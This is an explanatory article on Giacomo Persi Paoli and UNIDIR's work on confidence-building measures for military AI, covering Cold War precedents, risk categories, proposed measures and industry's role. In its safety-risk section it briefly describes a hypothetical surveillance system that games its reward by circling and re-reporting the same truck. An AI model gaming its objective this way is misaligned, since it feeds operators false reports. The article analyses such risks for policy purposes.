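# Giacomo Persi Paoli on confidence-building measures for military AI

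## What confidence-building measures are, and Persi Paoli's part in the UNIDIR work

Giacomo Persi Paoli heads the Security and Technology Programme at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva. He argues that states can lower the risks of military artificial intelligence (AI) without waiting for a treaty, by publishing their policies, exchanging information and keeping communication channels open. Diplomats call such voluntary steps confidence-building measures (CBMs). Their modern form dates from the Cold War, when governments in both blocs worried about surprise attack and accidental war.

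Persi Paoli spent 14 years as a warfare officer in the Italian Navy, according to his UNIDIR biography, *Giacomo Persi Paoli*. He later became Associate Director at RAND Europe, a policy research organisation, where he led the work on defence and security technology before joining UNIDIR.

UNIDIR's staff do research, advise governments and bring diplomats together with engineers, academics and companies. They cannot negotiate for any state, and the measures they propose take effect only if governments adopt them. The institute is autonomous within the UN and relies mostly on voluntary contributions. The UN's regular budget supplied $786,500 of the roughly $13.5 million that UNIDIR spent in 2025, according to figures in the Secretary-General's report *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026). In September 2025 the Secretary-General proposed consolidating UNIDIR into the UN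 Office for Disarmament Affairs while respecting its research independence. In June 2026 UNIDIR's trustees endorsed a gradual plan that leads to a more integrated model from 2028.

### Who wrote what

Persi Paoli's programme has produced several documents on CBMs for military AI, but he is the lead author of only one of those described here. *Modernizing Arms Control* (2020) examines what arms control tools could do about AI that helps commanders make decisions. He wrote it with the philosopher David Danks, the former Canadian disarmament ambassador Paul Meyer, and Kerstin Vignard, who had set up UNIDIR's work on autonomous weapons.

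Ioana Puscas, a researcher in Persi Paoli's programme, wrote the framing paper, the study of the risks (October 2023) and the final report (July 2024) for UNIDIR's later project on CBMs for AI, which ran from 2022 to 2024. In the framing paper, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), she thanked Persi Paoli for his "substantive input and guidance". In the final report, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: A Multilateral Perspective*, she thanked him for advice and guidance on the project and for reviewing the text.

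Persi Paoli therefore helped to steer the project, and some of his earlier thinking entered it through Puscas's framing paper, which quotes the 2020 report. Her paper does not necessarily represent his views, however, because each report carries a notice that the views in it are its authors' alone. Puscas adds that her list of possible measures does not necessarily reflect a UNIDIR position. By the time of the final report, nine governments and Microsoft were paying for the programme's AI work, so some of the states that would have to adopt CBMs were also funding the research on them.

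### How the measures work

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) provides the standard definition of confidence-building measures (CBMs), describing them as "planned procedures to prevent hostilities, to avert escalation, to reduce military tension" and to help countries trust each other. A government chooses which measures to adopt, and can act alone, with one rival, or with a whole region. The parties must share a wish to avoid war, but they don't need equal armed forces or a common view of the threat. For example, two governments that blame each other for a dispute can still agree to announce their manoeuvres in advance.

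Puscas sorts CBMs by what states commit to do. Under transparency measures, states disclose policies, activities or events. Under cooperation measures, they work together, for instance through contact points, consultations or training. Under constraint measures, they agree to limit a capability or behaviour. States have accepted constraint measures less often in multilateral talks than the other kinds.

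Four Cold War agreements show the mechanism.

- **The hotline, 1963.** The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct link between their leaders for use in a military crisis. It ran over a telegraph cable and a radio circuit, and the two governments used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. It removed no weapons. It gave each leader a way to ask what the other was doing before acting on a guess.
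- **The Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972.** The same two countries restricted some of their military activities in international waters and agreed on notification of naval exercises. A captain who knows that a drill is coming has less reason to read it as the start of an attack.
- **The Helsinki Final Act, 1975.** Thirty-five states agreed to exchange information about major military activities, to notify one another of them and to invite observers, all on a voluntary basis. The term "confidence-building measure" entered diplomatic language with this document.
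- **The Stockholm Document, 1986.** European security negotiators added verification, so that a state no longer had to take a neighbour's notice on faith. Persi Paoli and colleagues describe the result as the first set of verifiable CBMs that were militarily and politically binding. The document also put limits on the number of troops in military activities and tied those limits to prior notice.

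The Stockholm document, agreed eleven years after Helsinki, required far more of its signatories. Advocates of CBMs are encouraged by that growth, but it is weaker evidence that the measures themselves kept the peace, because both blocs already had an overwhelming reason to avoid a nuclear war. UNODA sees no correlation between the number of CBMs a state takes part in and its security. Puscas lists the usual ways CBMs fail, including selective implementation, deception and a change of course after domestic politics shift.

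CBMs also do not resolve the causes of a conflict. Two countries that claim the same valley will still both claim it after they install a hotline, but a patrol or a missile test is less likely to set off a war that neither government wanted. Mely Caballero-Anthony, a security scholar in Singapore who briefed the UN's disarmament advisory board in 2026, described the field's central paradox: states need CBMs most when trust is lowest, which is also when they are least willing to cooperate. In its discussion of nuclear weapons, as reported by the United Nations, the board partly answered this by distinguishing trust from confidence. Trust often takes sustained political effort, but some confidence-building measures, such as hotlines, can work between governments that distrust each other.

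### Treaties, norms and standards

In their 2020 report, Persi Paoli and colleagues compare CBMs with the other instruments that governments use to control arms. A treaty creates legal obligations, usually to limit or give up something. A dispute over compliance can end a treaty, as one between Russia and the United States ended the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles in 2019. A norm is a shared expectation about how responsible states behave, such as the 11 voluntary norms for the use of information technology that the UN General Assembly endorsed in 2015. A technical standard is a specification that a product or process can meet, and industry often takes the lead in writing it.

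Suppose two neighbouring countries fly AI-piloted drones near their common border. A treaty might ban such flights within 50 kilometres of the border. Under a norm, both governments would accept that responsible states keep these drones on their own side. Engineers could write a standard for how reliably the navigation software must work when it loses its satellite signal. As a confidence-building measure, each government would tell the other before a flight and name an officer to call if a drone went astray.

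In practice the categories overlap. Under the Hague Code of Conduct on ballistic missiles, for example, states make a political commitment to announce launches in advance. Persi Paoli and colleagues treat such codes as a bridge between voluntary rules and CBMs. A UN working group on cyber security, whose text is in UNIDIR's Cyber Policy Portal, held that CBMs can help states put norms into practice. Abandoning a voluntary measure can still have consequences. UNIDIR experts told Puscas at an internal workshop that governments have reacted sternly when others abruptly dropped reporting practices they had followed for decades.

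### Why military AI raises the same worry

Cold War planners feared that an exercise or an accident would look like the first move of a war. AI adds new ways for that to happen, because a state that sees a machine do something hostile usually cannot tell why the machine did it. Puscas gives the example of a drone that strays into a neighbour's airspace during high tension because its navigation software is faulty. The neighbour sees the border violation but not the fault that caused it. She also describes an air-defence system that mistakenly fires at a harmless object. Other failures are less dangerous in this respect. For example, an error in mission planning may harm an army's own operation without raising tension with anyone.

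Persi Paoli and colleagues make the same point in arms control terms. Specialists have normally treated accidents as a safety issue and escalation as a matter of intent, because they assumed that a human decides to escalate. Once armed forces hand more of the work to software that its operators do not fully understand, algorithms can escalate a crisis without anyone having chosen to.

They illustrate this with the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another and executed orders at prices as low as one penny and as high as $100,000. US shares lost nearly $1 trillion in value within minutes. They argue that the military systems of two adversaries could interact just as unexpectedly, and too fast for anyone to intervene. The comparison is strongest for systems that act on their own. A decision support system is software that advises military decision makers but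 does not itself use force, so a person can slow things down before force is used. This protection depends on whether the person questions the advice, and Persi Paoli and colleagues point to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it.

Software can raise the risk of war even when it works as designed. Military encounters short of war rarely escalate into war, partly because human commanders look for ways to avoid it. Puscas, drawing on work by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, warns that AI systems may be less flexible in this way.

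A CBM can affect what a state concludes when a neighbour's drone arrives, even though it cannot repair the drone's navigation. An air force that received notice of the flight and has a number to call has reason to ask about a malfunction before it shoots. Several writers have therefore returned to Cold War models. Puscas reports that Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 naval agreement. In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Miotto argues that states should draw on the Vienna Document, which built on the Stockholm measures, for the military uses of AI.

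Notice and contact points carry over easily from the older models to AI because they depend on conversation between governments. Verification, which made Stockholm an advance on Helsinki, is the hardest part to reproduce. An inspector can count tanks in a field, but Persi Paoli and colleagues point out that it is unclear how one would check algorithms when no internationally agreed standard of explainability or predictability exists.

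### The forum that covers only weapons

The UN already had a forum for part of this problem, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). It meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. States have formally discussed weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention there since 2017, and in 2019 the parties to the convention endorsed 11 guiding principles on these weapons. The group's chair put CBMs on the timetable for the March 2023 and March 2024 sessions, and states with very different aims for the talks spoke in favour of CBMs.

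Most military AI is not a weapon, though. Armed forces use it, or plan to, for sorting surveillance images, routing supplies, planning missions and recommending targets to a commander. A recommendation can lead to an attack just as an autonomous weapon can, but the program that produced it is outside the group's remit. In 2020 Persi Paoli and colleagues found that no international arms control effort had addressed decision support, in part because a human decision maker is always present and the legal and ethical concerns therefore seem smaller. Two years later, Puscas judged that nothing the GGE on LAWS might produce, even a binding treaty, could cover the full range of risks from military AI.

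Governments have since opened other channels. UNIDIR points to two General Assembly resolutions, 79/239 and 80/58, and to the international summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The UN also held informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, where Irma Argüello of the NPSGlobal Foundation spoke. In the policy brief that followed, *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI* (2026), she described risks that may emerge from interactions among systems, doctrines, suppliers, data and human operators, a much wider scope than weapons alone.

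## His argument for voluntary measures, from 2020 to 2026

In their 2020 report, Persi Paoli and colleagues base their case for voluntary measures on military software that does not fire weapons. They place decision support systems in a "digital grey zone" between AI-enabled weapons and everyday uses such as logistics. Armed forces rarely test this software as strictly as they test weapons and may bring it into service faster, yet it can influence a commander towards a choice that makes war more likely.

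### How advice can go wrong

Some problems come from the task itself, because "hostile action" has no clear boundary, whereas an image either contains a tank or doesn't. One observer may see a threat where another, who knows the local customs, sees someone helping. The software has to choose one interpretation, and the officer who receives it may never learn that there was another. Software trained on data from past conflicts can also fail when circumstances change, and a designer who corrects one bias in the data may introduce a different one.

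The officer can then trust the machine too much or too little. Besides automation bias, Persi Paoli and colleagues warn of "algorithmic aversion", which leads people to reject a sound recommendation because a machine produced it. Armed forces would have to train people against both errors.

In war, an enemy will also try to fool the system. Persi Paoli and colleagues cite an experiment in which software classified a plastic turtle as a rifle after researchers added what looked like noise to the image. In another, a few pieces of tape on a stop sign caused it to be classified as a yield sign. An enemy who did something similar to a military system could trick the side using it into hitting civilians or its own troops.

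These demonstrations and the Flash Crash come from civilian life. They show that such failures can happen, but not how often they would happen in a military system. Military use has since made the concern less hypothetical. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, describes the alarm over Israel's use of AI in Gaza to generate targets and support decisions. Israel denied that its systems select targets without human involvement, but released little about how they work.

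Persi Paoli and colleagues name four aims of arms control. Stability means removing reasons to strike first and preventing accidental war. Safety means reducing the dangers of military operations. Legality means compatibility with international law, and efficacy means giving states enough incentive to comply. Since software can escalate a crisis by accident, safety and stability are no longer separate aims. Besides knowing a rival's intentions, governments now need some idea of how the rival tests its software and who can overrule that software.

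### Why not wait for a treaty

By then, UN member states had discussed information technology and security for two decades without producing a binding agreement or even a definition of a cyber weapon. Persi Paoli and colleagues expected talks on military AI to have a similar result, because civilians and soldiers use the same technology, much of it is intangible, and relations between the great powers were poor. They judged that states would not negotiate a single treaty on military AI in the foreseeable future.

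That forecast has held up. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, described global talks on military AI as deadlocked. In November 2026 Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) noted that states had not yet agreed even on what outcome they wanted from the UN and REAIM processes. They made this point in *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture*, a SIPRI essay mainly about the role of companies.

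Persi Paoli and colleagues still see a role for law. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires its parties to review whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be lawful to use. States could agree that decision support software counts as a means or method of warfare, which would extend this requirement to it without a new treaty. Persi Paoli and colleagues also consider export controls, but more cautiously. When members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control group, restricted intrusion software in 2013, they unintentionally hampered cybersecurity research.

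The authors conclude that "softer" tools offer better prospects in the short term. This is a judgement about what governments will accept. Governments may accept a measure because it asks very little of them, so the authors still need to show that the softer tools do some good.

### Measures for governments, companies and scientists

Persi Paoli and colleagues describe publishing a national framework for decision support as a "relatively accessible" measure for governments. The framework would include a government's AI strategy, policies and directives, and its guidelines for testing, validation and data management. It could also describe how the government conducts legal reviews, though not necessarily the results.

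A government could publish a rule that its targeting software must pass tests against deliberately misleading images, and that its lawyers must review the software again after every major update. A rival would then learn that someone is checking for errors like mistaking a turtle for a rifle, and its diplomats would know what to ask about. The rival still wouldn't know how good the software is or whether it passed. Governments without rules of their own could copy this one.

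The US Department of Defense set a precedent when it published its directive on autonomy in weapon systems, the first public national directive of this kind. Persi Paoli and colleagues report that the directive shaped the terms of the UN talks on autonomous weapons and the positions of some other states. They offer no evidence on whether it led any rival to trust the United States more.

Other measures depend on the participants. For governments, the authors' model is the Biological Weapons Convention, whose parties agreed to exchange information to reduce doubts and suspicions. Military AI has no such convention, so officials have to meet in bilateral dialogues or on the margins of other gatherings. The authors want these meetings to continue even when the talk stays general, because they think the contacts often matter more than the content. Middle powers, industry groups and civil society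 organisations could bring the major military powers together.

Governments would spell out their requirements to industry, and companies would disclose to governments how they develop and test their products and where those products fail. Technical standards would help with this exchange and with building confidence between states. In a crisis, an official could say that a system meets a known standard of explainability, and the other side would know what that meant. In 2020 no standard was mature enough for certifying military decision support.

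**Scientists** could begin exchanges before anyone turns an idea into a product or a military capability. They could discuss the risks of particular military uses at conferences or through prize competitions, without touching classified material. The authors point to an annual student contest in synthetic biology, where teams must consider the safety and security of what they build. They also mention a proposal for a neutral international AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre. They like this outer layer of measures because most of the expertise is there and bad relations between governments may disturb it less.

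### Why a state would go first

This doesn't explain why a military would volunteer information. Persi Paoli and colleagues partly blame the phrase "AI arms race" for the secrecy. People who believe they are in a race keep their work secret and may field it before it is safe, to be first. If the goal were reliable and explainable technology that fits well with existing systems, states and companies would have their own reasons to develop common standards, however they later used the technology. Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest that one state, or a few like-minded ones, could start and set an example for the rest.

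The first half of this argument has a gap, because every armed force wants software that works but can pursue reliability on its own without telling its rivals anything. The benefit of disclosure is that it can help avoid a build-up based on wrong guesses about the other side. The authors also make this argument, which is the better one, but the benefit depends on the rival believing what it reads.

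The idea of starting small has since had something like a trial. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, and the group of endorsers grew to more than 50 states. Marijan describes them as largely like-minded. She also points out that, under the declaration, a state's methods and data sources should be transparent to its own defence personnel. This internal transparency does little to help a neighbouring state interpret a stray drone.

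### Checking what states disclose

Persi Paoli and colleagues take a list of eleven features of a successful confidence-building measure from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. One is that others can verify the measure, especially when they are expected to reciprocate. Yet Persi Paoli and colleagues concede that soft tools may be hard to verify and enforce.

Some measures are much harder to check than others. Anyone can confirm that a government has published a policy, and a foreign ministry can test a contact point by calling it. Finding out whether an army follows its own testing guidelines is much harder, and establishing what its software will do is harder still. The two passages are compatible if states begin with measures that others can easily check, though these also reveal the least. Beginning there fits another mark on the list, that measures should start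 small.

The paper draws on biology and chemistry, where inspectors also face things they can't simply count. They rely more on risk assessment and spot checks than on strict accounting. In the early 1990s, a group of government experts examined 21 possible ways to verify the Biological Weapons Convention and found that some would work better in combination. The paper concludes from such cases that verification is possible "when rooted on well-established multilateral, legally binding instruments".

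They favour voluntary measures because a treaty is out of reach, but they also find that verification has worked best under treaties. The Stockholm Document, a political commitment with verification, partly resolves this problem. A similar commitment for military AI might secure a visit to a test site, but someone would still have to decide what the visitors may see.

Outsiders might see very little because of secrecy. Persi Paoli and colleagues call military AI a "double black box", an opaque program inside an organisation that rarely explains itself. Outside overseers already examine some government uses of AI, in areas such as child welfare, but Persi Paoli and colleagues doubt they could do the same for many military systems. They therefore propose less demanding measures. States can describe a procedure without releasing its results, and scientists can talk before the work becomes secret.

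Marijan distinguishes internal transparency, where a military's own people understand a system, from external transparency, where other states or the public learn about it. Militaries accept internal transparency far more readily. External transparency is also risky, because details of how a system works could help an attacker poison its data. She agrees that CBMs matter more because outside evaluation looks unlikely in the near term.

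In their 2020 report, Persi Paoli and colleagues hoped governments would publish testing guidelines. Marijan is more pessimistic on this point and does not expect states to share how they certify systems for use in new conditions, information that would overlap with those guidelines. The American directive shows that states can publish general rules, but her doubt seems stronger for detailed procedures, which would reveal the most to a rival. She also wants a binding agreement with clear red lines, and thinks transparency can supplement regulation but not replace it. Persi Paoli and colleagues would not necessarily object, as they rule out no tool in principle. They differ from her mainly in emphasizing what to do while no such agreement exists.

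### Turning to each military's own rules

From 2024 Persi Paoli developed these ideas with Yasmin Afina, a researcher in his programme. He co-wrote all the papers described here, so they record joint positions. In *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, Afina and Persi Paoli (2024) set out six priorities that experts had chosen that March at the first Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE), a project UNIDIR runs with Microsoft. One priority was trust. They wrote that CBMs would be "key" to trust between states, along with exchanges of practice and an effort to take politics out of the subject. They now also asked whether people could trust the technology itself, the commander who uses it and the company that supplies it.

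To keep arguments over definitions from holding up the talks, Afina and Persi Paoli also proposed that UNIDIR maintain a "living" lexicon of how different states use words such as "autonomy" and "control". Governments could look up what others meant by a word without having to agree on a definition. The measure is modest but useful, because a published policy won't reassure a government that misreads its main terms.

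While the UN Secretary-General was collecting views on military AI in 2025, Persi Paoli and Afina (2025) published *AI in the Military Domain*, which gave governments background and questions to help them form a national position on uses other than autonomous weapons. A state has to work out its policy before it can disclose it, so this kind of help prepares states for disclosure, the measure that the 2020 report called relatively accessible.

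Persi Paoli and Afina's notes of May 2025 went to the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an expert body that the Dutch government initiated. Persi Paoli belongs to its expert advisory group, according to his speaker biography for Singapore International Cyber Week. In the first note, *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2025), he and Afina class CBMs as strategic tools, alongside international law and export controls, then turn to what they call "tactical governance", meaning the rules and routines inside each country's defence establishment. Their reasons include the difficulty of negotiating new treaties and the extensive scholarship that already exists on the strategic tools.

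At the tactical level, a defence ministry can refuse to buy a system that has not passed tests for bias and resistance to attack. Operating procedures can specify who may switch a system on and how to take back control when it fails. Rules of engagement, the orders that state when a military may use force, can let software flag a target but require a person to confirm it. Commanders can confine an autonomous system to a set area or time. Persi Paoli and Afina allow for exceptions. If a swarm of drones attacks a warship, for example, a higher authority might approve fire without a person in the loop.

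The note's link to CBMs is a suggestion about doctrine, the guidance on how a military prepares for and conducts war. Persi Paoli and Afina accept that states may keep their AI doctrine secret, but say they could release a "shortened, sanitized and unclassified summary" to foster trust. This extends the 2020 compromise to a more sensitive document. The six steps that close the note do not include CBMs.

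The note mostly adds detail to the older proposal rather than replacing it. A government that adopted these rules would have a national framework worth publishing. A neighbour would have less to fear from a drone that could not leave a known area. But Persi Paoli and Afina present such limits as orders to a state's own forces and don't propose exchanging them with other states. They also acknowledge that militaries align their internal rules only where doing so brings a military advantage, for example within an alliance. Rivals, who most need to understand one another, may end up with quite different rules and no duty to explain them.

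In the second note, *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Afina and Persi Paoli (2025) are less optimistic about one of the options from 2020. They expect that a "CERN for AI" would probably have little influence on military uses because the subject is too sensitive, though it might do more for disaster relief or the protection of civilians. This weakens the hope that scientific exchange, at least in its most ambitious form, could get around political mistrust. They remain positive about regional meetings, where officials can trade information informally and find their counterparts in other countries, though such meetings are costly and participants want clearer aims.

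### Companies as experts, funders and suppliers

In their 2020 report, Persi Paoli and colleagues argued that arms control discussions should include companies because a large part of the AI expertise outside government is in industry. Scientists helped to design the verification of the nuclear test ban, and the body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons employs hundreds of technical experts, but much of the outside expertise in those fields was in universities. Persi Paoli and colleagues found the AI industry's leaders "noticeably absent" from the talks on autonomous weapons. They also said that companies had responsibilities of their own, including to engage consistently with regulators.

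They acknowledged that many states may feel that a company's specialist on a national delegation has a real or perceived conflict of interest. They answered only that diplomats would need new ways to bring in the expertise.

UNIDIR has since tried some voluntary measures. In February 2026, at the REAIM summit in Spain, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched work on voluntary guidelines for companies. UNIDIR (2026) reports that they also held a closed-door discussion there with industry representatives. *Industry responsibility in developing military AI* (Khotcholava, 2026) justifies the guidelines on the grounds that companies make design choices long before a military deploys anything. A CBM between governments would come too late to affect those choices, so the guidelines address a gap.

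In their SIPRI essay, Blanchard and Bruun warn of regulatory capture, which in this context means that companies' participation turns into undue influence over policies, norms and standards. States insist that they alone will make the decisions, but Blanchard and Bruun reply that formal control does not guarantee independent judgement. They add that officials must know enough to set the terms of industry's involvement. They also see clear advantages in talking to companies, and their own institute, SIPRI (2026), hosted a closed dialogue between states and industry that September.

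Their warning concerns multilateral policymaking and is not a charge against UNIDIR, but it is a useful test for Persi Paoli's programme, which disclosed funding from Microsoft in the 2020 report, Puscas's framing paper and the 2024 paper with Afina. Nothing in these papers shows that the money changed a conclusion. A 2024 recommendation that states recognise one another's regulations would lower costs for companies that sell in several countries, but it could also help governments avoid a patchwork of rules.

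The new guidelines raise the question more directly. According to UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain*, they should show governments what responsible procurement looks like. Microsoft and Hitachi America are among the contributors, so companies are helping to write advice that governments may use when buying from companies. Civil society, academics and states are due to take part too, which should reduce any one firm's influence. But some contributors have chosen not to appear on the public list, so governments relying on it can't allow for the interests of any companies left off it.

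## The ten measures UNIDIR put to states

In her framing paper of December 2022, Puscas planned UNIDIR's project on CBMs for AI in two phases. She would first map the risks, then bring governments and other experts together to discuss which measures might reduce them. She began with the risks because technical specialists usually study them one field at a time, which leaves diplomats without an overview. Most states also had no published position or strategy on AI, and few had one for defence.

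The project's scope widened over time. The framing paper covers only military uses, while the risk study of October 2023 deals with international peace and security in general. In the final report of July 2024, Puscas says that the project is not limited to military uses. The wider scope suits risks that can begin outside the military, such as the misuse of drug-discovery software to design poisons. But it also moved the project away from software that advises commanders, which was the main concern of Persi Paoli and colleagues in 2020.

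### Six kinds of risk

In *AI and International Security*, Puscas (2023) divides the risks into two groups of three. The first group comes from the technology and from how people work with it.

- **Safety risks** are failures that nobody intended. A program that has learned to recognise ships from thousands of pictures may still miss one in unusual weather. Specialists call this brittleness: the program works well under familiar conditions and breaks down outside them. A system can also follow its instructions too literally. Puscas imagines one that earns a reward for each military truck it detects, and learns to circle a small area and report the same truck repeatedly.
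- **Cybersecurity risks** come from deliberate attacks. An attacker can copy a model by recording its answers, corrupt the data it learns from, or overload its hardware until it slows down or stops. To make a drone misidentify targets, the attacker may not need to touch the drone, because breaking into the model at the company that developed it could be enough.
- **Human–machine interaction risks** can arise even when the technology works. The US Army's Patriot missile system was involved in several friendly-fire incidents in the early 2000s. Puscas (2023), in *AI Risks Taxonomy*, a short version of the study, says that the system did not fail in a technical sense. Its operators trusted it too much, and its interfaces were poor.

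The second group concerns what AI could do to relations between states.

- **Miscalculation** happens when AI gives a government a wrong or biased picture of a rival. Open sources account for 80 to 90 per cent of intelligence activity in many states, so analysts have a strong incentive to let software sort the material.
- **Escalation** can be deliberate, accidental or inadvertent. An accident might be the incorrect use of a weapon. In inadvertent escalation, a state intentionally crosses a line that it considers harmless but its adversary does not. AI in a nuclear early-warning system could contribute by misreading ordinary movements and raising the alert level.
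- **Proliferation** is the spread of dangerous capabilities. Researchers have shown that open-source software can design toxic molecules, although turning a design into a physical weapon is much harder. AI software also spreads easily, since others can adapt it cheaply once someone has built it.

Puscas stresses that these risks feed one another. A brittle program makes an error, an operator who trusts it too much fails to notice, and a neighbouring government then miscalculates. She did not rank the risks, because she thought states should choose the priorities. The final report therefore still includes the basic question "Build confidence about what exactly?" for states to answer.

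### Precedents for each type of measure

Before proposing anything for AI, Puscas collected measures that states had already accepted in other fields. She grouped them by the three types described earlier.

Her examples of transparency include the Biological Weapons Convention, whose parties exchange data on research laboratories and report unusual outbreaks of disease. For cooperation, she cites a 2016 decision by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) under which each participating state nominates a contact point for cyber security. The precedent for constraint is the 1999 version of the Vienna Document, which limits how many exercises with more than 40,000 troops or 900 battle tanks a state may hold within three years.

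Puscas counts a measure as a constraint only if it explicitly calls for a limit. A promise to announce troop movements implies that a state will not make unannounced ones, but she still classes it as a transparency measure.

### What a state would do under each measure

Puscas offered states ten measures as "food for thought", not as a prescription or a UNIDIR position. She mixed broad proposals with narrow ones so that governments could find out how much cooperation they were comfortable with.

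| Measure | What a state would do |
|---|---|
| National AI strategies | Commit publicly to writing a strategy if it has none, and share advice on how to write one |
| Expert work on safety terms and standards | Send specialists to agree on definitions and standards with their foreign counterparts, and perhaps help to set up a new international forum on safety |
| Legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons | Publish the main steps of its reviews and the departments involved, without sensitive details, and pay to train reviewers |
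| Military-to-military dialogues | Meet other armed forces regularly to discuss doctrine, rules of engagement and scenarios that could escalate, then pass the results on to its own forces |
| Civilian research on safety and cybersecurity | Fund research at universities and support Track II exchanges, in which scientists and academics meet without speaking for governments |
| Limits on particular applications | Agree with other states on unacceptable risks and refrain from using AI in those areas, for instance through a joint declaration |
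| Code of conduct for autonomous weapons | Accept "rules of the road", red lines for deployment and ways to avoid unintended escalation |
| Sharing of testing practice | Publish good practice and lessons from testing and evaluating AI |
| Non-proliferation and prevention of misuse | Add AI to its domestic controls against the spread of weapons, and raise AI risks in other disarmament bodies |
| A new expert group on CBMs | Help to create a group of governmental experts, perhaps under the General Assembly, that meets regularly to work out further measures |

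The type of some measures depends on how a state carries them out. Puscas gives the example of legal reviews, which count as transparency if a government publishes its procedure and as cooperation if it trains another country's lawyers. Only the limits on applications and the code of conduct clearly involve constraint. Funding safety research and tightening domestic controls, two of the options a state could pursue alone, fit none of the three types well. They may reduce the danger, but they build confidence abroad only if other governments hear about them.

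The list also covers the six risks unevenly. Several measures address safety, and one addresses proliferation directly. None specifically addresses human–machine interaction, although the Patriot incidents show how much can go wrong there. Decision support gets little attention. It comes up mainly in the military dialogues, where officers could also discuss AI that is not part of a weapon.

### No hotline and no duty to report incidents

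The ten measures do not include a crisis hotline, contact points, or a duty to notify other states of incidents. Puscas mentions that states could develop an incident-reporting mechanism or database, and suggests that scientists could exchange good practice on reporting. Neither would oblige a government to notify other states of an incident.

The omission is surprising because her own report contains the precedents. In 2017 the UN Disarmament Commission recommended direct communication channels and advance notice of major manoeuvres as practical measures for conventional weapons. Governments that already have a military hotline can use it to discuss AI, so the gap matters less between them. States could also include a hotline in the code of conduct.

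Puscas's risk study gives a fuller version of her stray-drone example. An air force sends a surveillance drone to watch movements along a contested border. The drone navigates partly by computer vision, in case an enemy jams its satellite signal. The landscape of mountains, lakes and villages confuses the software, and the drone crosses into the neighbour's airspace during a period of high tension. The neighbour may take this for a provocation or an attack and open fire at once.

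**Before the flight**, several of the ten measures could help. If another air force had published its test results, the drone's engineers might have known that lakes cause trouble for this kind of software. In a military dialogue, officers from the two countries could have talked through this case. An agreed limit would help most, because if both governments kept AI-navigated drones 30 kilometres from the border, operators would have some time to notice a fault and recall the aircraft. The code of conduct might not help, because it concerns autonomous weapons and this drone is unarmed.

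During the incursion, the neighbour's air-defence commander has perhaps a few minutes to respond. None of the measures would provide information about this particular drone. The commander might remember from a dialogue that such drones sometimes stray, and might even know an officer on the other side, but none of the measures requires anyone there to answer the phone.

Afterwards, the government that sent the drone could explain the fault in terms both sides' experts had already agreed on. The two armed forces could examine the incident at their next meeting. Other countries that use similar software would learn about the fault only if that government chose to make it public.

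The incidents agreement that Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed in 2021 would fill much of this gap. As Puscas summarises it, the agreement would set rules of acceptable behaviour for autonomous systems, have states share information about deployments, and open channels for consultation between militaries. The air-defence commander could use those channels to contact the other military.

Advance notice is less promising here. A navy can announce an exercise without spoiling it, but an air force that wants to observe its neighbour's troops has good reason to keep the flight secret. Governments would also have to decide which deployments to report. Horowitz and Scharre, writing for the Washington think tank CNAS (2021), point out that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a discrete one like missiles or submarines. Their agreement deals with autonomous systems, so unlike UNIDIR's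 list, it would not obviously cover software that only advises a commander.

In 2023 OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop on CBMs for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The participants included crisis hotlines and incident sharing among their measures. They also discussed steps that AI companies could take themselves, such as publishing documentation about their models, marking AI-generated content and testing systems jointly. UNIDIR's list is mainly for governments, which command the armed forces. Companies are more likely to know why a model failed, so a hotline between two defence ministries would work better if each could quickly reach its AI supplier.

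### Testing a measure with five questions

In its 2013 report, a group of government experts on outer space devised a test of whether a CBM is specific enough to work. The group asked who should carry out a measure, what it consists of, why it is worth doing, when it should happen and how. It then asked the same five questions about verification, such as who could confirm that a state had done what it promised. Puscas reproduces the test but does not apply it to her ten measures.

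The military dialogues do fairly well. Armed forces would hold them, and the subjects are clear enough: doctrine, rules of engagement and scenarios that could escalate. The benefit is also clear, since officers who know how the other side would treat a stray drone are less likely to misjudge its response. Puscas suggests annual meetings as one option, but software may change every few weeks, so the participants would probably need a way to call an extra session.

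Verification is harder, because each side can confirm that the other attended but not that it described its doctrine honestly. Puscas wants the results to circulate within each country's forces, but a foreign government could hardly check whether they had reached the crew of a radar station near the border. A joint table-top exercise would be a partial test, because officers who had never received the briefing would probably show it in their decisions. Puscas recommends such exercises for future talks, though to help states clarify their positions rather than to verify compliance.

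The proposal to share testing practice does worse on the same questions. Anyone can confirm that a document exists, but the proposal does not specify what the document must contain or how often a state should update it, so a page of general principles would be enough.

### Lessons from biology, cyber security and space

At an internal workshop, UNIDIR's specialists compared how CBMs had fared in other fields. The clearest warning is the Biological Weapons Convention. Persi Paoli and colleagues used its information exchange as a model in 2020, but in the 2024 report Puscas calls states' submissions "scant and inconsistent". Some governments lack trained staff, but she says unwillingness is the bigger and more persistent problem.

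Even the forms that states submit can raise new doubts, although the exchange is meant to remove them. A government may report no major changes although its biotechnology industry has advanced a great deal, or its agencies may fail to coordinate and make mistakes on the form. Other states then find that the form contradicts public information. Critics have also warned that scientific advances could make the forms outdated.

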